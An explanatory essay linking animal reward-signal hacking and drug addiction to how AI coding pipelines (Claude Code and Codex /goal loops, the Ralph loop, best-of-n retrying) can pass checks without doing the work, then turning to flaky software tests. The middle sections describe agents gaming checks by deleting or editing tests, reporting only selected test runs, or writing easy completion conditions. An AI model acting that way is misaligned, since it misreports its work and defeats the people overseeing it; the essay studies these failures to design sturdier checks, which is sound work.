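A likely check on the tongue is a second sensor further along the digestive tract. In *The gut–brain axis mediates sugar preference*, Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues (2020) offered mice a choice between sugar and an artificial sweetener. The mice drank both at first, but within two days they were drinking almost only sugar. The researchers traced the change to gut sensors that respond to glucose and signal to the brain through the vagus nerve. When they silenced the brain cells that receive this signal, the mice did not develop the preference.

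An older experiment, which Keramati and Gutkin describe, separated the mouth from the rest of the body. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but showed no interest in one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach through a tube. Yet they stopped drinking according to the total that had gone in, by whichever route. The mouth governed what they learned to do and the body governed when they stopped, so a false taste could start them drinking but could not by itself satisfy them. (Sugar seems to differ from water here, since Tan and colleagues' mice did learn from their guts. Keramati and Gutkin's model, which gives unsensed nutrients no reward at all, needs amending on this point.)

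Some checks on an animal's senses come hours later. A rat that falls ill well after tasting a new food will avoid that taste, so it does not keep eating a poisonous food because the flavour is pleasant. Delayed checks work less well against a drug that feels good in seconds and does its damage over years.

Animals might have all this equipment for reasons other than defence against sensor hacking. The gut has to detect sugar anyway to digest it and release the right hormones. The connection from the gut to preference looks more like a protection, because it corrects what the animal seeks when taste and nourishment disagree. But its ordinary function may be to teach animals which real foods are richest, with resistance to saccharin as a side effect.

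The blood–brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's blood vessels, probably protects the reward system only as a by-product. It keeps out many substances, including dopamine, which is why doctors treat Parkinson's disease with a precursor that can cross. An animal therefore can't raise its brain's dopamine by eating foods that contain it, such as bananas. The barrier also keeps out poisons and keeps salt levels around nerve cells steady, and those benefits would explain it even if no animal had ever taken a drug. Its protection of the reward system is also incomplete, since cocaine and heroin cross it easily.

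Tolerance can protect body temperature, but it does not necessarily protect the signal of reward. Rats that receive alcohol after a distinctive cue show a large drop in body temperature on the first day, but the drop gradually disappears over eight days. If they then get the cue without the alcohol, their temperature rises above normal, because they have learned to warm themselves in advance. According to the review *Heroin and its metabolites*, however, morphine makes rats more responsive to rewarding brain stimulation, and several weeks of increasing doses produced no tolerance to that effect. In the cocaine model, the body's adjustment itself drives intake up, so an adaptation that defends a variable can make the animal work harder to disturb it.

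Natural selection works against any lineage that satisfies a sensory signal but neglects the state it tracks, because its members leave fewer descendants. The best evidence that selection can produce specific protections comes from cuckoos, which exploit other birds' senses by laying eggs in their nests. Nicholas Davies and Michael Brooke (1989) put model eggs in the nests of various British birds. Species that cuckoos can use as hosts often threw out eggs that did not match their own, but species whose diet or nest sites had probably always kept cuckoos from using them mostly accepted the eggs. A general ability to spot odd eggs would not produce this difference.

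The false signal in that case comes from another species, however, and selection had many generations to respond. It has had no time to respond to electrodes and little time to respond to purified cocaine. Selection also only has to make hacking rare enough, under ancestral conditions, to do little harm.

### Why most drug users do not become addicted

If a drug can supply the signal directly, we need to explain why so many people try one and stop. James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler (1994) interviewed a national sample of Americans aged 15 to 54 and found that 32% of those who had ever used tobacco had been dependent on it at some point. The share was 23% for heroin, 17% for cocaine, 15% for alcohol and 9% for cannabis. These figures understate the lifetime risk because some of the younger users could still become dependent. Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) estimated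 the lifetime chance of dependence at 21% for cocaine users and 68% for nicotine users. For most drugs, then, most users do not become addicted, but cigarettes are an exception.

Many users in these surveys have had little exposure, since someone who took cocaine twice at parties counts as a user. Rats with access to the drug for only an hour a day do not escalate their intake either. Escalation also varies between individuals. In *Withdrawal from escalated cocaine self-administration impairs reversal learning*, more anxious rats escalated more, and anxiety accounted for about a third of the variation in a small group.

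Alternatives seem to matter at least as much. Magalie Lenoir, Serge Ahmed and colleagues (2007) gave rats a choice between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin. 94% preferred the saccharin, itself a false signal of food, to a drug that looks irresistible in a bare cage. A rat with one lever and nothing else to do may be a poor guide to how people live, and the critique *Rethinking computational models of addiction* suggests that models of addiction may be misaligned with the experience they are meant to explain.

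The most telling human evidence comes from American soldiers in Vietnam, where heroin was cheap, pure and easy to get. Lee Robins followed a sample of them after their return and found that about a fifth had been addicted in Vietnam. Of those, only about 12% relapsed even briefly in the next three years. They already knew what heroin does, and it could still act on the same sensors in their brains, but the supply of the drug, the company they kept and what else they had to do had changed.

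## What do automated AI pipelines sense, and how could they act on it?

Most automated AI pipelines sense a verdict on their work from a test program or an AI model acting as judge. The working agent can change that verdict by doing the job, but often also by changing the tests or the evidence the judge reads. Claude Code's /goal command is a convenient example because Anthropic has published how the command determines when to stop.

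### The /goal loop

Anthropic released /goal in May 2026. The command's manual page, Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, gives as an example the condition "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". (Linting is an automatic check for careless or suspicious code.) The command then runs a cycle:

1. Claude takes the condition as its first instruction and starts work, reading and editing files and running commands.
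2. When Claude finishes a turn, Claude Code sends the condition and the conversation so far to a second model, by default Anthropic's small, fast Haiku.
3. This second model, the evaluator, returns a verdict with a short reason.
4. If the verdict is "not yet met", Claude starts another turn and uses the reason as guidance. If it is "met", Claude Code ends the run and records the goal as achieved. If it is "impossible", meaning that the evaluator thinks nothing could ever satisfy the condition, Claude Code ends the run and records a failure.

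VentureBeat's May report on the command described only two verdicts, done and not done. Either the report left out the third or Anthropic has added it since. The third verdict matters because, without it, an agent that can't complete its task can only continue until something stops it or pass the check without having done the work.

In PCT's terms, the evaluator's verdict is the perceptual signal, another turn of work is the output, and the condition is the reference. Unlike a thermostat setting, the condition also tells the evaluator what to look for, so bad wording produces both a wrong target and a poor sensor. Claude receives the same text, so it knows what the evaluator is supposed to measure, whereas a boiler has no information about what its thermostat measures.

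### What the evaluator can see

The evaluator judges only what Claude has put into the conversation. It doesn't run commands or read files. A condition about tests works because Claude runs the tests and the result appears in the conversation.

Several steps therefore separate the software from the verdict, and Claude influences all of them. It edits the software, chooses which tests to run, and writes the commentary on the results. If it runs 37 of the 40 invoicing tests and reports that all the tests it ran have passed, the evaluator might notice the missing three if it is careful, but it cannot check for itself.

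Anthropic advises users to write conditions with this in mind. A good condition includes one measurable end state, such as an empty queue of bug reports, and a way for Claude to prove it, such as showing that the test command finished without an error. It also includes anything that must not change along the way, such as the other test files. Users can add a limit, such as "stop after 20 turns".

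The stated check probably helps most, because it replaces Claude's general impression of success with specific output. But even the turn limit depends on the conversation, since according to Anthropic, Claude reports its progress against the limit and the evaluator judges from that report. Claude Code does have one safeguard that works independently of the evaluator. It stops the loop and returns control to the user if Claude keeps replying for several turns without using any tools.

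Users can install a different sensor through hooks, which are user-defined checks that run at fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic's guide to hooks, the check on the decision to stop can be a script, a model that judges from the information it receives, or a second agent that can open files and run commands for up to 50 turns. The guide describes the second agent as experimental and recommends scripts for serious work.

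### Who decides that the work is done

OpenAI had added a /goal command to Codex, its coding agent, a few days earlier, on 30 April. Until then, as Vaughan (2026) explains in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI*, Codex stopped after each request, and a user with unfinished work had to type another prompt. The user therefore acted as the sensor, checking whether any work remained. With the new command, as Willison (2026) put it in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Codex keeps looping until it judges the goal complete or uses up its budget of tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

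Unlike Claude Code, Codex has no separate judge by default. According to OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, the working model compares the objective with the evidence and marks the goal complete itself. It can open any file and rerun any test, which Claude's evaluator cannot do, but it is judging its own work. OpenAI tries to compensate with a prompt, added between turns, that instructs the model to check each part of the objective against the actual files and outputs, and not to accept passing tests as sufficient proof.

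VentureBeat quotes Sean Brownell of the software company Sprinklr as saying "you can't trust a model to judge its own homework". The article opens with a code migration that looked finished. It took days to discover that several pieces had never compiled. The article gives no company or date, so the example illustrates the worry but is weak evidence of how often this happens.

In a third design, the judge is independent of the writer and can inspect both the work and its sources. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026) describes a run on Anthropic's Managed Agents service in which an agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast charging for electric cars. After each draft, a fresh grader that could not see the writer's reasoning opened the brief, fetched every web page it cited and compared the brief with a rubric, a written list of requirements.

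The grader rejected the first draft for two faults. One was citing a news article for the losses of EVgo, a charging company, when the rubric required an annual or quarterly report filed with the US securities regulator. The writer then cited a press release that EVgo had filed on the regulator's website, and the grader rejected that draft too. The third version passed, about 13 minutes after the start.

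That pass may well have been false. The rubric asked for the operator's most recent report, and the brief gave EVgo's loss for 2024. EVgo should have filed its 2025 report by the time of the run in May 2026, but neither the grader's verdict nor Nowicki and Bhat's commentary mentions this. If the report was out of date, the loop stopped because the grader overlooked the requirement that it be the most recent, and not because anyone had tampered with anything.

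Nowicki and Bhat warn that graders tend to approve everything unless the rubric requires them to produce evidence. A grader told to check that the brief "covers" electricity charges can approve a paragraph on the subject without opening a source. They recommend requiring a specific figure. The loop also has a limit on rounds. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* sets it at three by default and 20 at most, and the service reports reaching the limit as a different result from success.

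Loops that repair failing builds get their signal from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a proposed code change every five minutes and fixes whatever the continuous-integration service reports as broken. Such a service builds and tests each change itself, usually on another machine, so a misleading summary in the conversation would not change its report. However, the tests and build instructions usually sit in the same repository as the code, so an agent with permission to edit the code can often edit them too.

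The Ralph loop, a Claude Code plugin, lets the agent directly control the signal the loop checks. It repeats the same prompt each time the agent tries to stop. The user can choose a phrase, called the completion promise, that the agent outputs to declare the work finished. *Ralph Loop Command* (remorses, 2026), a developer's posted copy of the command, includes a rule that the agent may output the phrase only when it is true. Apart from an optional limit on the number of rounds, the loop relies on the agent following that rule.

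### Two routes to a pass

In the thermostat calculation, someone else put the lamp under the thermometer. In a pipeline, the agent itself may be able to supply the error. Let x be the real work done towards the purpose, and let t be the agent's direct influence on the check, meaning anything that improves the verdict without advancing the purpose. Then

p = x + t

where p is the perceptual signal. The error is r − p, so it disappears whenever x + t = r. If a complete job counts as 1, the loop is satisfied with x = 1 and t = 0, with x = 0 and t = 1, or with 0.6 of one and 0.4 of the other. In the invoicing example, correcting the rounding is x, while writing in the expected answers for the three amounts in the tests is t.

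Standard control models often leave this second route out. In *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, Eslami and Yu (2026) write equations for AI agents that help to run vehicles, robots and other physical systems. In their basic equations, the agent's action changes the state of the system, and the observation depends on that state and on outside disturbances, so the action has no direct effect on the observation. This simplification is sensible for a robot that cannot touch its own camera, but not for a coding agent that can write to its test folder.

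The equation for p shows only that the loop accepts any mixture of work and gaming. To predict which mixtures are more likely, we also need to know how hard each route is.

Suppose that each route gets harder the further the agent goes along it, so that the work costs ax² and the gaming costs bt². The cheapest way to reach x + t = 1 is the mixture at which a little more of either would cost the same:

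2ax = 2bt, so t = a/(a + b)

If gaming is nine times as costly as work, b = 9a and t = 0.1. The agent does 90% of the job and games the rest. The total cost is 0.9a, which is less than the cost, a, of doing the whole job. If gaming is 99 times as costly, t drops to 0.01. It never reaches zero, because the first bit of gaming adds almost nothing to the total cost, while the last bit of real work adds the most.

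That conclusion depends heavily on the choice of squares. Gaming might also carry a fixed penalty, however little of it the model does, such as the effort of finding the test folder or a reluctance acquired in training. Mixing in some gaming saves only 0.1a in the example, so if the fixed penalty is larger than that, doing all the work gives the lowest total. The example shows that making gaming harder may not eliminate it, but it does not show that some gaming is inevitable. Nothing in the loop calculates the mixture with the lowest total, either. An agent with a limited budget will probably find easy routes before hard ones, but that is an assumption about how agents search.

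A pass/fail check changes the result because it usually gives no credit for a mixture of work and gaming. Nine-tenths of a repair may leave the test failing, while deleting the test earns the pass without any repair. The agent therefore has to choose one or the other. When b = 9a, gaming the check completely is nine times as hard as doing all the work, so the agent does the work, whereas a graded score would have left 10% gaming. But if the task becomes more than nine times as hard, gaming the check completely becomes the easier route. On this model, a pipeline could behave well on ordinary jobs and then game its check on a very hard one, with no change in the agent or the check. If the job can't be done at all, gaming is the only way to pass, which is a good reason to have an "impossible" verdict.

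A run can still combine real fixes with gaming, since each test passes or fails separately. An agent might repair the code behind two of the three failing invoicing tests and delete the third.

### Three conditions for gaming

For an agent to game its check, t has to rise above zero. That requires three things:

1. A path to the check exists, so that something the agent can do would change the verdict without achieving the purpose.
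2. Search or foresight finds the path.
3. Nothing else that the system controls for rules it out.

If any one of them is missing, t stays at zero. False passes can still happen, because a judge can make mistakes that the agent did nothing to cause. If all three hold, gaming is possible, and how often it happens depends on the relative difficulty of the two routes.

An ordinary thermostat fails the first condition because its boiler has no separate path to the thermometer. The pedal gave Olds's rats such a path, which they found by accident. A coding agent's path may be write access to the tests, a case the tests leave out, or an evaluator that accepts what it reads without checking it.

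An agent can find a way to pass a check by trying changes until one works, or by reading the check and working out what would satisfy it. The evaluator's reasons for failing an attempt help in both cases. If the evaluator reports that "two tests in the rounding file still fail," the agent learns where to repair the code and also which tests are keeping the run from ending.

Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) offers some practical evidence of foresight. The security company used Codex's /goal to look for flaws in widely used open-source software, in a joint project with OpenAI. Its engineers found that any outcome they defined could be satisfied in ways they had not intended, and that the model was often the first to spot the shortcuts. Before a run starts, they now ask Codex to list the shortcuts a lazy model might take and to rewrite the goal to exclude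 them.

The company also noticed that Codex tended not to read the whole codebase, even when explicitly asked to. It built a tool that records which lines Codex has read, without relying on Codex's own account. The example does not show that Codex skipped lines to satisfy a check, and the company gives no figures for how often Codex left lines unread.

The third condition concerns what else the system holds steady. A constraint such as "no other test file is modified" adds a second controlled variable, the number of changes to those files, with a reference value of zero. If the system controls that variable well, it can't game the check by changing those files. But under /goal the same evaluator judges the constraint from the same conversation, so the constraint may share the weakness it is supposed to fix. Anthropic's hooks guide says that Claude can change files through shell commands as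 well as through its editing tool. It recommends that users who need to catch every change have a script scan the files after each turn.

Adding requirements can also replace one problem with another. When Trail of Bits used /goal to audit zlib, a data-compression library, Codex kept returning to the same part of the code. The engineers then asked for wider coverage in the prompt, and Codex pursued coverage but got worse at searching for bugs. They had more success when they removed coverage from the prompt and assigned each run a separate part of the code. Pursuing coverage was not gaming, because both aims were legitimate, but it suggests that a constraint can become the agent's goal.

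The model's own dispositions may also rule out a path. The Ralph loop relies on the agent caring about not stating falsehoods, since typing the phrase is easy. A forum post, *Ralph-wiggum is Bad and Anthropic Should Fix It*, quotes a further rule from the plugin that forbids a false promise even if the agent believes the task is impossible. When the post's author asked Claude Opus 4.5 about this rule, the model objected that it turned its commitment to honesty into a weapon. The author got the same objection each time, but the prompts asked for the model's opinion, and what a model says about a rule is weak evidence of what it would do after fifty failed attempts. The complaint still identifies a real fault in the design, because an honest agent with an impossible task has no way to stop when there is no limit on rounds and no verdict of "impossible".

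### Where the comparison with a control loop breaks down

The verdicts are discrete, so an agent that is one test short gets the same "not yet met" as one that has barely started. To decide what to do next, the agent has to rely on the evaluator's short reason or on the test results. The sum p = x + t is therefore a simplification that suits a score, such as the percentage of tests passed, better than a judge's yes or no.

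The pipeline's reference also comes from outside, because a user types the condition with /goal. In this respect the pipeline is more like a thermostat than an animal, whose reference values come from within.

That distinction is already becoming less clear. Codex can set a goal for itself, and Trail of Bits recommends using it that way. The highest of Eslami and Yu's five levels of agency covers systems that change their own objectives while running. Such a system can also remove its error by lowering r until r − p reaches zero. An agent that writes its own completion condition could write an easy one, without touching the tests or misreporting anything.

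The biggest difference between a thermostat and a language model is that the model can represent the purpose itself. A thermostat's only representation of the room is its reading. A model told to make the invoicing tests pass can work out that the user wants correct invoices, and it may check amounts that no test covers. The evaluator can also withhold "met" if the conversation shows that Claude deleted the three failing tests, even though every remaining test passes. OpenAI's instruction to look beyond passing tests is useful only if models can distinguish passing the tests from achieving the purpose.

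So the agent may be controlling its own estimate of x as well as the verdict, or instead of it, and we can't tell which from the layout of the loop. Understanding the purpose also affects two of the three conditions in opposite ways. It may give the agent a reason to reject a false pass, but an agent that knows exactly how the tests differ from the purpose can also find a false pass more easily.

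## Can blind retrying against a fixed check produce false passes?

Blind retrying can produce false passes even if the pipeline doesn't understand the check and gets no feedback from it. Some attempts will be wrong in a way the check misses, so the pipeline only has to keep making fresh attempts and stop at the first one the check accepts.

In the simplest case, every attempt is independent. The model starts from the same instructions each time and keeps no record of its failures, so it is as likely to pass on the twentieth attempt as on the first. (An agent that learns from each result can change its chances.) The check is fixed, so it always returns the same result for the same output, unlike the erratic software tests that engineers rerun until they pass.

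### The arithmetic of retrying

For a given task, let a be the chance that an attempt is right and passes, and b the chance that it is wrong and passes. The chance that the check rejects the attempt and the pipeline tries again is 1 − a − b.

To accept a wrong output on try k, the pipeline must first go through k − 1 rejections, so the chance of this is (1 − a − b)ᵏ⁻¹ × b. Adding up the first n tries gives

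chance of a false pass within n tries = b/(a + b) × (1 − (1 − a − b)ⁿ)

The chance of a true pass is the same expression with a in place of the b on top. True and false passes therefore stay in the ratio a to b whatever n is, and

chance that an accepted output is right = a/(a + b)

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.05, about 91% of accepted outputs are right, whether the pipeline is allowed one try or a thousand. Retrying raises the chance of a false pass from 5% to about 9% and the chance of a true pass from 50% to about 91%. For a single task like this one, retrying looks worthwhile.

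A real pipeline gets tasks of mixed difficulty and usually can't tell which are hard. Suppose a batch of 100 tasks has 60 like the one above and 40 that the system can't solve. For those 40, a = 0, but wrong attempts still pass the check 5% of the time.

| Tries allowed per task | True passes | False passes | Share of passes that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 | 86% |
| 3 | 50 | 11 | 82% |
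| 5 | 54 | 14 | 79% |
| 10 | 55 | 22 | 72% |
| 20 | 55 | 31 | 64% |

Later tries produce a larger share of false passes because most of the tasks still open are impossible ones. The check's reliability and the model's ability to get bad work past it stay the same from the first try to the twentieth. After five tries, only about one of the 60 feasible tasks is left, compared with 31 of the 40 impossible ones. The next 15 tries add one true pass and about 17 false ones. With no limit on tries, every impossible task eventually passes, and the batch ends with 55 true passes and 45 false ones.

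### Resampling on programming tasks

Retrying can make a cheap model perform like an expensive one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave a DeepSeek model 250 independent attempts at each problem in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. The model solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. But the study used the same tests to select successful attempts and to score them, so any false pass counted as a success.

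Brown and colleagues also found that, in a set of programming-contest problems, known correct solutions failed the tests for 35 of the 122 problems they could check. Such wrong rejections reduce a. If a check rejected half of the right attempts in the first example, a would fall to 0.25, and only 83% of accepted outputs would be right.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) seems to be the first full account of how false passes limit retrying. Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises with a few tests each. Other researchers had already written much larger sets of hidden tests for both. Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 50 attempts per exercise from each model (at least 200 on HumanEval), then ran the hidden tests on the attempts that passed the original tests.

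The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passes that were wrong. One exercise asked for the positive numbers in a list. A weak model's solution returned them but cut off the decimals. It passed without anyone gaming the tests, because the original tests used only whole numbers.

Because of these false passes, a model's accuracy can't exceed the share of its passing answers that are correct, averaged over the tasks, even with unlimited attempts. For several weaker models, this limit was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study, so retrying could not have closed the gap.

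Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a false pass does harm, as a hidden bug would. They scored each true pass as 1, subtracted a penalty for each false pass, and treated computing as free. The best number of attempts was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero. The results are similar for the batch of 100, where the best limit is four tries with a penalty of 1, two with a penalty of 4, and zero with a penalty of 8.

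They attribute the low numbers to task difficulty, as in the batch. For one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, they estimated that 58% of the HumanEval tasks were easy, where the model got 87% of attempts right, and that the rest were hard, where it got 13% right. The tests passed about a quarter of wrong attempts. On those figures, 84% of passes on the first try would be correct, but only 72% of passes would be correct if the model could retry without limit.

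However, the best number of attempts varied considerably. For some model families it was much higher when the penalty was low, and Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why. Much of the effect also came from a subset of exercises with poor tests. The models date from 2024 or earlier and were solving short exercises, so the measured rates are a poor guide to how a current agent would perform on a large codebase. The formulas still apply to such an agent if its attempts are independent, but using them would require measuring its a and b.

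### Do stronger models produce fewer false passes?

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, Microsoft Research, October 2026) derives the same formula for a pipeline that makes N attempts and picks one at random from those the check accepts. The paper is about how to divide a fixed budget between making attempts and checking them, and it reuses published samples from seven benchmarks.

One of its results seems to contradict the earlier study. Across 17 models on HumanEval, stronger models' wrong answers passed the original tests more often, with rates ranging from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' finding, but that study measured the share of passing answers that were wrong, whereas Iyengar measured the share of wrong answers that passed.

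Both results can hold because a strong model gives few wrong answers. Suppose the strong model is right 90% of the time and the weak one 10%. Combining these invented figures with the measured pass rates, 97% of the strong model's passes are right, compared with 88% of the weak model's. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the general formula, which shows that if wrong answers pass at a fixed rate, the share of passes that are wrong falls as the model's accuracy rises.

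On a task beyond both models, the advantage reverses. Every attempt is wrong, so b is the rate at which wrong answers pass. If the HumanEval rates held there, the strong model would get a false pass within five tries 84% of the time, and the weak model 7%. They may not hold, because they are averages over tasks that GPT-4o could mostly solve. The rates probably differ because a strong model's wrong answers are nearly correct, and a handful of tests won't catch them. A team that upgrades its model but keeps its old tests should therefore measure b again.

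When a check gives a score, its pass mark can be reset to compensate for a stronger model's wrong answers passing more often. An ordinary test suite has no pass mark to reset. Iyengar compared two Llama models on 500 mathematics problems, using 19 reward models (models trained to score answers). With a fixed pass mark, the stronger Llama's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker one's under 16 of the 19 reward models. When the pass mark was reset for each Llama so that 90% of its right answers passed, this was true under only nine, about what chance would give.

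### Why extra judges add less than expected

When the check is an AI judge, an obvious way to reduce b is to add more judges. If nine judges made independent mistakes and each accepted 10% of wrong answers, all nine would accept only one wrong answer in a billion.

But judges tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models' errors coincide, more so among accurate models and among those that share a developer or a base architecture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula, k judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ carry about as much information as

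k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which here is 3.5. As k grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so adding judges of the same kind without limit would never be worth five independent ones.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) describes a worse case, in which the correlation was 0.39 and nine judges were equivalent to only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of roughly 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one item. A pipeline that retries until a panel like this agrees is still exposed to the mistakes the judges share.

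The damage depends on the task. Iyengar had data on eight AI judges and about 11,000 wrong answers to the same 500 mathematics problems. A third of those answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine votes, with some judges voting more than once, raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of right answers from 93% to 96%. The share of correct final answers barely changed. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. With 64 attempts per question, the majority vote raised the share of correct final answers by 4.8 percentage points.

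More votes amplify the verdict most judges already tend to give, whether it is right or wrong. They make accepted answers more reliable only if they multiply the acceptance rate of right answers by a larger factor than that of wrong ones. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes beforehand on a small set of examples with known correct verdicts.

### Keeping the highest score

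Some pipelines use best-of-n instead of a pass mark. They generate n candidates, score them all and keep the one with the highest score. Extra attempts at a single task can then reduce the chance of ending up with a right answer, which never happens with a pass mark.

To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a large reward model stand in for the truth. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, used each small one to pick the best of n answers, and scored the picks with the large one. At first the true score rose with n, and then it fell, although the small model's own scores kept rising. The true gain over a single answer followed

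gain = d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far picking the best of n moves the outputs away from what the model usually produces. The constant α reflects how useful the score is at first, and β reflects how quickly it becomes misleading. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Beyond that, the selected answer is worse on average than a single random answer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using up to 1,000 candidates and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

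The decline is slow because d grows slowly, from about 2.4 for 1,000 candidates to 3.2 for 60,000. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gain would peak at around 150 candidates and be a third lower at 60,000.

Ordinary noise doesn't explain the decline in true quality, which must have another cause, such as the extremal effect. If the score were the true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise (the regressional form of Goodhart's law), the highest-scoring answer would be worse than it looked, but its true quality would still rise with n.

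A better judge raises the peak, but training one takes far more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and up to 8,192 candidates. They varied M, the number of comparisons used to train the small reward model, from 600 to 300,000. The best gain they could reach rose in line with √(log M), which increases only from 2.5 to 3.6 when M grows 500-fold. In some tests log M fitted about as well, but both curves flatten quickly. In both studies another AI model supplied the "true" scores, so neither directly measured what people would have thought of the answers.

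Picking the candidate with the top score isn't always worse than using a pass mark. Iyengar shows that with many candidates, the result of picking the top score depends on how reliable the score is at the top of its range, whereas the result of using a pass mark depends on average reliability among everything accepted. On the mathematics problems, picking the top score from one combined scorer gave 86–93% correct answers, compared with about 81% for AI judges giving a yes or no. On the science questions, the same method gave about 43%, worse than asking a single judge once.

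### How good does a check have to be?

Retrying is safe if b is tiny, so one could object that the problem is bad checks rather than retrying. For some work, b is tiny. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows, so a pipeline can retry thousands of times with little risk, provided that the formal statement matches what its author meant.

How low b must be depends on the number of tries and the difficulty of the tasks. To expect fewer than one false pass from the 40 impossible tasks in the batch, b would have to be below about 1 in 800 with 20 tries, and below 1 in 10,000 with the 250 tries that Brown and colleagues allowed. The example assumed a b of 1 in 20. On feasible tasks, the limit on b depends on a. For 99% of accepted outputs to be right, b can be at most a/99, which is about 1 in 200 when half of all attempts succeed and about 1 in 10,000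 when only one in a hundred does. The checks therefore have to be most accurate on the hardest tasks, where retrying is most tempting.

Measured rates are often far from this. The AI judges accepted about half of the wrong mathematics answers, and the HumanEval tests passed 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs. Averages can also mislead, because rates can differ widely between problems. Iyengar ran the public tests for 140 programming-contest problems and found that they passed no wrong programs on most problems but many on a few. Strengthening the tests for those few would remove most of the false passes.

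More checking helps up to a point. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system that breaks mathematical proofs into smaller and smaller parts to look for errors. Finer division caught more wrong proofs at first and then stopped helping. *NOVA* (2026), a theoretical paper on using AI for discovery, adds that if the rate of wrong acceptances stays fixed while new genuine results become rarer, invalid results can accumulate faster than genuine ones.

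An easier precaution is to record how many tries each pass took, so that readers can tell early passes from late ones. In the batch of 100, a pass on the first try is right 86% of the time, a pass on the fifth 41%, and a pass on the tenth less than 2%.

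## What has rerunning failed software tests until they pass done to software quality?

Rerunning failed tests saves developers a lot of time, but it also lets some intermittent faults into finished software. Nobody seems to have counted how many. Tests still catch a fault that makes them fail on every run, but a fault that appears only on some runs will nearly always get through if developers rerun the test enough times.

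Developers who rerun a failed test until it passes do so without changing the software, unlike a pipeline that makes a new attempt each time.

### Why developers rerun tests

Many software teams use a continuous-integration service to build and test each change before it joins the shared code. Each run is called a build. A failed build is shown in red and a successful one in green, and many projects won't accept a change until its build is green.

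A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on exactly the same code. Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, give an example from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. The test checks that printing a huge image doesn't crash the browser. In one build it timed out after 31 seconds, then passed in 15 seconds on the second run. Chromium's developers traced the problem to the test's heavy use of graphics memory, which occasionally crashes the process that handles graphics. (A user who prints a huge image might run into the same crash, so it isn't obvious that the first result was the wrong one.)

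Even a very low rate of flakiness can make most builds fail. If 1,000 tests each fail once in 1,000 runs without a real fault, the chance that they all pass is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so about 63% of fault-free builds fail. If one change in 20 has a real fault, and the fault always makes the build fail, only about one failed build in 13 has a real fault. Rerunning just the failed tests once nearly eliminates the false failures, because the chance that any of the 1,000 tests fails twice in a row without a real fault is about 0.1%.

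Micco (2016) reported in *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* that almost 16% of Google's tests were flaky to some degree. About 84% of changes from passing to failing involved a flaky test. Not all of these failures were necessarily false alarms, since a flaky test can also fail because of a real fault. According to *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021), Google spent between 2% and 16% of its testing budget on rerunning flaky tests.

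### What a rerun can hide

Suppose a change introduces a fault that makes a test fail in 30% of runs, perhaps because two parts of the program sometimes write to the same record at once. A single run misses the fault 70% of the time. If the team accepts the change when any of three runs passes, the fault is caught only if all three fail, so it gets through 97.3% of the time (1 − 0.3³).

| How often the fault makes the test fail | Gets through with one run | With up to three runs | With up to six runs |
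|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of runs | 70% | 97.3% | 99.9% |
| 90% of runs | 10% | 27% | 47% |
| 99% of runs | 1% | 3% | 6% |
| Every run | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures assume that runs and tests fail independently, which is often untrue. Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer (2025), in *Systemic Flakiness*, studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests per cluster. If the 1,000 tests in the first example failed only in groups of ten, about 10% of clean builds would fail instead of 63%. An immediate rerun may also hit the same overloaded server as the first run. Reruns would then clear fewer false alarms and hide fewer real faults than the figures above imply.

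### How often people rerun builds

*Empirical Study of Restarted and Flaky Builds on Travis CI* (2020) was the first large study of the practice. Restarting a build on Travis CI, a continuous-integration service that many open-source projects used, erased the original result. Durieux, Le Goues and colleagues therefore recorded 3.3 million builds as they happened, between October and December 2019, and checked later which had changed.

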